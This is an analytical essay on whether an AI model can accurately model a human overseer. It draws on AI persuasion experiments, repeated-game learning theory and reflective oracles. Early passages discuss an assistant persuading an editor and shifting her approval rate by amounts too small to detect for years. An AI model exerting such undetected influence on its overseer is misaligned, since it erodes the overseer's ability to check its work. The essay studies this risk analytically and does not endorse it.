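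Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger of AI persuasion to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. An overseer has less freedom to avoid them. If the assistant argues for a draft, the editor's job is to consider the argument. The larger effect may therefore be a better guide when the AI defends its proposals, and the smaller one when it mostly does routine work. Neither figure transfers directly, since the participants were forming political opinions, not checking an AI's work.

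If the editor's approval rate rose from 50% to 71%, a standard statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting the change from about 80 letters before it and 80 after it, which is less than two days' work for each period. If the rate rose only to 51%, the test would need about 39,000 letters from each period, or more than three years' work at 50 letters a day and 250 days a year. A small influence could therefore make an exact model wrong for years before anyone had enough data to notice. The 1-point effect is also an average, so some individuals may have moved much further.

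Other experiments also found that AI can be very persuasive when people engage with its arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including four world debating champions. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that opinions shifted roughly 5 points more when people talked to an AI than when they talked to a top debater or a canvasser. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. That fits the gap between the open and covert conversations, though it could also mean that such persuasion is hard to observe.

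The content of an argument seems to matter more than how the AI presents it. The AI in *Just the Facts* reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points when it offered facts without being told to persuade, and by about the same amount when the researchers framed the exchange as a debate. Of the variations they tried, only removing the facts credibly changed the effect. This makes the editor harder to model in one respect, because to predict her response to a new argument, the assistant has to know how she would weigh facts she has never seen.

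### Old records and a changed person

In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalized conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The editor who reads today's letter may therefore still be reacting to one from three weeks ago. The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't account for such lasting effects, because it assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before.

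Her policy always covered histories that include weeks of working with the assistant, so strictly speaking it has not changed. But records from before the assistant arrived contain no such histories. A learner could match 40 years of her old decisions perfectly and still be wrong about most of what she does after a month of reading the assistant's drafts. Records of other editors who have used the assistant would help, as long as those editors react as she does. Those records may also be a poor guide when the developer releases a new version that writes differently.

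The assistant can keep updating as the human changes, and if its prior has a grain of truth, its forecasts will eventually become accurate for the interactions that actually occur. But those interactions depend partly on the assistant's own choices, so it will not necessarily learn what she would have wanted if it had sent different drafts or had never been there.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people whose behavior changes because they are still finding out what they like. They note that earlier work on modeling human feedback mostly assumes that the person follows a fixed policy. Their example is a viewer who tries many kinds of films before discovering that thrillers are her favorite. If she watches several comedies in her first week, an observer who then recommends comedies has mistaken her exploration for a preference.

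What an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on how she explores. If her choices become, on average, about as good as always picking the best option, the observer can do nearly as well by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. Over any number of choices, the observer then loses at most one more unit of reward in total than she does, if a single choice is worth at most one unit. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values each of the other options. Once she watches only thrillers, for example, the observer can't tell from her choices whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

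The observer can learn more if she keeps choosing the other options occasionally, picks better ones more often according to a known formula, and gradually learns their true value to her. The observer can then work out her values from how often she picks each option. For example, if she still watches a comedy one night in three, she probably doesn't dislike comedies much.

Both results assume that her true preferences stay fixed while she learns about them. This may be reasonable if an editor is discovering that she likes short letters. It is less reasonable if she has come to like them because the assistant kept sending them, in which case the guarantees no longer apply.

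## Hypothesis classes in which the learner and the human model each other

An editor who rejects a good draft to discourage a habit must have some idea of how the assistant learns. To predict what she will do, the assistant has to model that idea, which partly concerns what the assistant expects from her. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy explains that if two agents try to do this by simulation, Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, and the computation never ends. Omega avoided this loop only because Bob didn't simulate Omega in return. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) cite a comic example from the film *The Princess Bride*, in which Vizzini tries to guess which of two cups holds poison from what Westley would expect him to guess.

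Agents can also learn about each other without simulation. Each starts with a prior over the other's possible policies and updates it as they interact. But the other agent chooses its policy based on its own prior, so the hypothesis class has to include the policies that agents with such priors would choose. The grain of truth problem in game theory is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

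### Players who learn each other

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is about players who repeat one game forever. They see every move, know their own payoffs, and play a best response to their beliefs, meaning the policy with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. Players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth learn to predict each other and eventually play something close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which neither player could gain by switching alone.

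A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a class can meet the condition. In each round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. These include a policy that never defects first. After the first defection, every candidate defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect first, if ever. The best response is therefore always one of the candidates, whatever initial weights the player gives them.

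Adding a single strategy to this class can put the best response outside it. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best response may then be to defect once and then offer to cooperate again, which no candidate in the class ever does. They consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

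### Why best responses keep falling outside the class

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) showed how general the difficulty is. One of its examples is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ.

The editor and the assistant could play this game as a drill. Every day the assistant plants an error on page 1 or page 2 of a practice letter, and the editor has time to check only one page. She scores a point if she finds the error; otherwise the assistant does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose each page with probability 1/2.

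Suppose the editor and the assistant each think the other follows one of three rules: choose page 1 every day, choose page 2 every day, or toss a coin every day. If a player gives all three rules some probability, none of them is a best response, because a best response adapts to what the other player does. One best response is to adapt once, after the first day. The editor then always checks the page where she saw the first error, and the assistant always uses the page she skipped on the first day.

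Suppose she checks page 1 on the first day and the error is on page 2. From then on she checks page 2 every day. The assistant keeps planting errors on page 2, because she skipped that page on the first day, and she finds every later error. Since the assistant has seen her check both pages, it rules out both constant rules and is certain that she tosses a coin. After a thousand days of page 2, it still gives even odds that she will check page 1. It has no reason to move the errors, because neither page is better against a coin.

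Nachbar's theorem covers much richer sets of rules, as long as they are what he calls neutral. A neutral set doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it treats the two players and their options alike. It includes trivial variants of any rule it contains, and at least one non-random version of every random rule. In matching pennies and many similar games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every combination of rules in a neutral set and also find a best response inside that set. The argument has three steps:

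1. Take any non-random rule in the set that the assistant might use. The set also contains a trivial variant with which the editor always checks the page that the assistant's rule picks.
2. If she used that variant, the assistant would lose every day. If it could learn to predict this, it would do better to switch pages at some point, so its rule was not a best response.
3. Random rules don't help, because a random rule is a best response only if every non-random rule it mixes is one too.

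Adding more complicated rules to the set also makes the best responses more complicated, so they still fall outside it. In the 1997 version, Nachbar concludes that in many games each player will pick a policy that the other had ruled out completely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalizes the result. Nachbar claims only that keeping an open mind about the other player isn't enough to make learning succeed, not that learning has to fail.

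An overseer usually wants the assistant to do well, so a game of pure conflict may be the wrong test. Suppose instead that each of them proofreads one page of a two-page letter, and both gain only if they pick different pages. If one always picks page 1, the other can defeat that rule only by always picking page 1 too, which hurts both equally. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players only need to be able to learn the play that results when both of them optimize, and don't need to be able to predict a partner who would act this way. Norman shows that broad sets of rules can meet this weaker requirement in many coordination games, though not in matching pennies.

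Shared interests don't guarantee success, however. If the proofreaders consider the same three rules as before and both start on page 1, each may switch to page 2, decide that the other must be tossing a coin, and see no reason to move. Nobody then proofreads page 1 again. Nachbar gives an example of this kind too.

### Matching pennies with private tastes

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young dropped all restrictions on the players' beliefs but kept perfect rationality. They also added a little private information. Before play begins, every payoff changes by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and each player learns only their own payoffs. In their example, two people play matching pennies for ice cream, milk shakes, coke or chips, and neither knows how much the other likes these.

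In the drill, suppose finding an error on page 1 is worth 1.03 points to the editor and finding one on page 2 is worth 0.98. For simplicity, both players care only about the current day. Let p be the probability the editor assigns to today's error being on page 1.

1. Checking page 1 is worth 1.03p to her, and checking page 2 is worth 0.98(1 − p). The two are equal only if p is exactly 98/201, or about 48.8%. At any other value, she checks one of the pages for certain.
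2. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the record of play, but not on the tastes that chance gave her. One could number all the possible records 1, 2, 3 and so on, so one could also number all the forecasts she might ever make. The probability that a random point on a continuous range matches anything on a numbered list is zero.
3. So she never has a reason to randomize, and neither does the assistant.
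4. If they choose the same page, the assistant's forecast was bad, because with a good one it would have used the other page. If they choose different pages, hers was bad.

At least one of them is therefore badly wrong every day. Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who look ahead. Their result covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their options, provided the random amounts are small enough. In these games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. According to the published abstract, the bad forecasts occur a positive fraction of the time.

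With some learning methods, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, so the editor checks each page about half the time. The assistant may give the two pages even odds every day, even though a perfectly rational editor with her tastes has already chosen one. An onlooker might not notice the error, because the predictions look accurate on average.

This theorem assumes that the editor has private tastes and is perfectly rational. Real editors have private tastes, but they are not perfectly rational, and hardly anyone chooses with certainty between two options of almost equal value. If the editor's chance of checking page 1 rises gradually with the advantage of checking it, her choice can be random without an exact tie, and the first step of the proof fails. A slightly erratic overseer may therefore be easier to predict correctly than a perfectly rational one.

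### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with an imaginary device. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers questions of a certain type in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question names a program, a history and a number p, and asks whether the program will output 1 after that history with a probability greater than p. The oracle has to follow three rules:

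- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases it may answer either way, or at random.

Alice can now ask the oracle about Bob instead of running him. She asks whether his probability of a 1 is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about a thousandth wide. Bob can do the same with Alice. If a program would run forever without output, the oracle divides the missing probability between 0 and 1, so every program has a complete policy.

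The difficult case is a program that queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 30% of the time, and the second rule then requires the oracle to answer no every time. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 0 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and the third rule allows a random answer.

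The assistant could handle the editor who defies every printed verdict in the same way, by choosing the verdict with a coin toss. Her probability of approving would then be exactly 1/2, which is a fixed point even though she never hears the number. Each verdict she reads is still false. But a program that asks the oracle about her without telling her anything can find her true probability.

### A class that contains its own optimal agents

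One such hypothesis class consists of all programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. It includes every ordinary program, since a program can ignore the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that the class also includes both the forecasts of a Bayesian agent with a prior over the whole class and a best response to those forecasts.

The best response works as follows when there are two actions. Let V₁ and V₂ be their expected values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a helper program that outputs 1 with probability

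(V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If the first action is worth 0.6 and the second 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. Without the oracle, an agent could estimate the two values more and more closely and still never know whether they were equal.

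Each agent's best response is therefore a policy that the others consider possible. As Leike writes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with a prior over this class has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

The earlier impossibility theorems don't apply because the reflective class violates their assumptions. Nachbar's theorem requires the class to contain a non-random version of every random policy. The reflective class contains a random policy that, on day t, does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program number t. Every non-random program in the class differs from this policy on some day, so the class contains no non-random version of it. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs from a continuous range, but in this framework a program has to compute them. The numbers that programs can compute have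 a total probability of zero in a continuous range, so a theorem that holds for almost all payoffs may hold for none of these. People's preferences presumably aren't precise to infinitely many decimal places, so this second exception seems reasonable for humans.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper did not fully prove Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion for Bayesian players, and they supply the proof for repeated games whose rules the players know. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require them to randomize. Their version also handles more than two actions, so the editor could approve, reject or return a draft.

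If the players don't know what game they are playing, a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always shows heads. Each could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each starts out almost certain that if it departs from its own routine, it will never get any reward again, so neither tries.

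Agents can avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current weights, act on it for a while, and then pick again. The probability that such an agent is playing close to a best response tends to one. This is less reassuring for an assistant with one editor and a limited number of clients, because acting for weeks on a randomly chosen theory of her could do damage that later learning can't undo.

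No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues show how a program can approach one. The program gives provisional answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 2^(−k). It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and revises its answers if it finds a contradiction. Then it moves on to k + 1. The answers eventually settle, which makes the oracle limit-computable, but nobody can tell when they have settled. For ten questions, there are already about 10^30 possible sets of provisional answers. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical".

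### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also use a reflective oracle to construct an agent that can consistently predict its own future actions, as an assistant has to do when it plans over many letters. The agent has a prior over its own policy as well as its environment. Before each action, it works out how good each option would be if it then acted as its self-model predicts, and picks the best. This replaces the usual search through long sequences of future actions.

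*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a broader theory on the same idea. Its agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. An agent's own choices can therefore be evidence about other agents. If two identical copies of an AI play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably make the same choice, and so both cooperate, whereas under classical game theory both should defect.

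With a reflective oracle, these agents have a grain of truth about the universe they share. Meulemans and colleagues prove that they then come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

The theory also gives agents a reason to expect others to resemble them. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. A prior that favors short descriptions therefore favors universes with similar agents. This preference is sensible for AI systems built from the same base model, one of Meulemans and colleagues' examples.

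This prior is riskier with a human overseer. An assistant with it would at first expect the editor to reason much as the assistant does. Her decisions would correct this expectation wherever they revealed a difference, but in situations that had not yet come up, the assistant might go on assuming that she would do what it would do.

### Whether the overseer needs the same oracle

Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles, and that the solution works only if all agents use the same one. In effect, someone would have to coordinate the design of every agent centrally.

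Suppose Alice queries the oracle for Bob's most likely output and copies it, while Bob does the same with Alice's. An oracle that predicts 1 for both is consistent, and so is an oracle that predicts 0 for both. If Alice uses the first oracle and Bob uses the second, Alice outputs 1 and Bob outputs 0, so both predictions are wrong.

No one designed people to match an AI, and Wyeth and colleagues agree that a shared oracle is hard to justify for humans. They speculate, though, that members of a common culture might come close to having one. Culture settles some questions like Alice and Bob's, such as which side of a corridor to walk on, and an assistant that learns from people's writing may pick up the same answers. But culture doesn't determine most of what a particular editor thinks of a particular draft, which an exact model of that editor must also predict.

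The best reply to Kosoy is that the editor doesn't need an oracle, because only agents that use one have to share it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains every policy that an ordinary program can compute to any desired accuracy, whichever reflective oracle the class relies on. They also show that an agent with a suitable prior over the class learns to predict any policy in it, whether or not that policy is good. If the editor's policy is computable, the assistant therefore has a grain of truth about her, even if her own picture of the assistant is crude or mistaken. She may never learn to predict the assistant, in which case the two may never reach an equilibrium. Value learning doesn't require one, because only the assistant's predictions have to be right.

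The oracle becomes useful when the editor consults a copy of the assistant before she decides. Irreflexivity prevents an ordinary learner from handling this case, but the reflective class can include both her and the copy. The copy uses the same oracle because the same developer built it, so the central coordination that Kosoy objects to already exists here. If she consults another company's AI of similar power, Kosoy's objection still applies.

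This reply shows that a suitable class exists, but not that anyone could run a learner that uses it. For a practical assistant, the regress has to end some other way, perhaps through the editor's own limits. Wyeth and colleagues note that people have limited computing power, so their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. The editor may think about what the assistant expects from her, and perhaps about what it believes she expects, but she is unlikely to go ten levels further. An exact model of her has to include only the levels she uses, and a much larger assistant may have enough computing power to run such a model.

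Of these theorems' assumptions, the one a human comes closest to meeting is that her policy is computable. She doesn't always choose the best response to her beliefs, those beliefs almost certainly give no weight to the assistant's exact policy, and she has no oracle to share. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that her policy is computable, but they have not shown that it isn't. If her policy is computable, the assistant's hypothesis class can contain it even if she meets none of the other assumptions.
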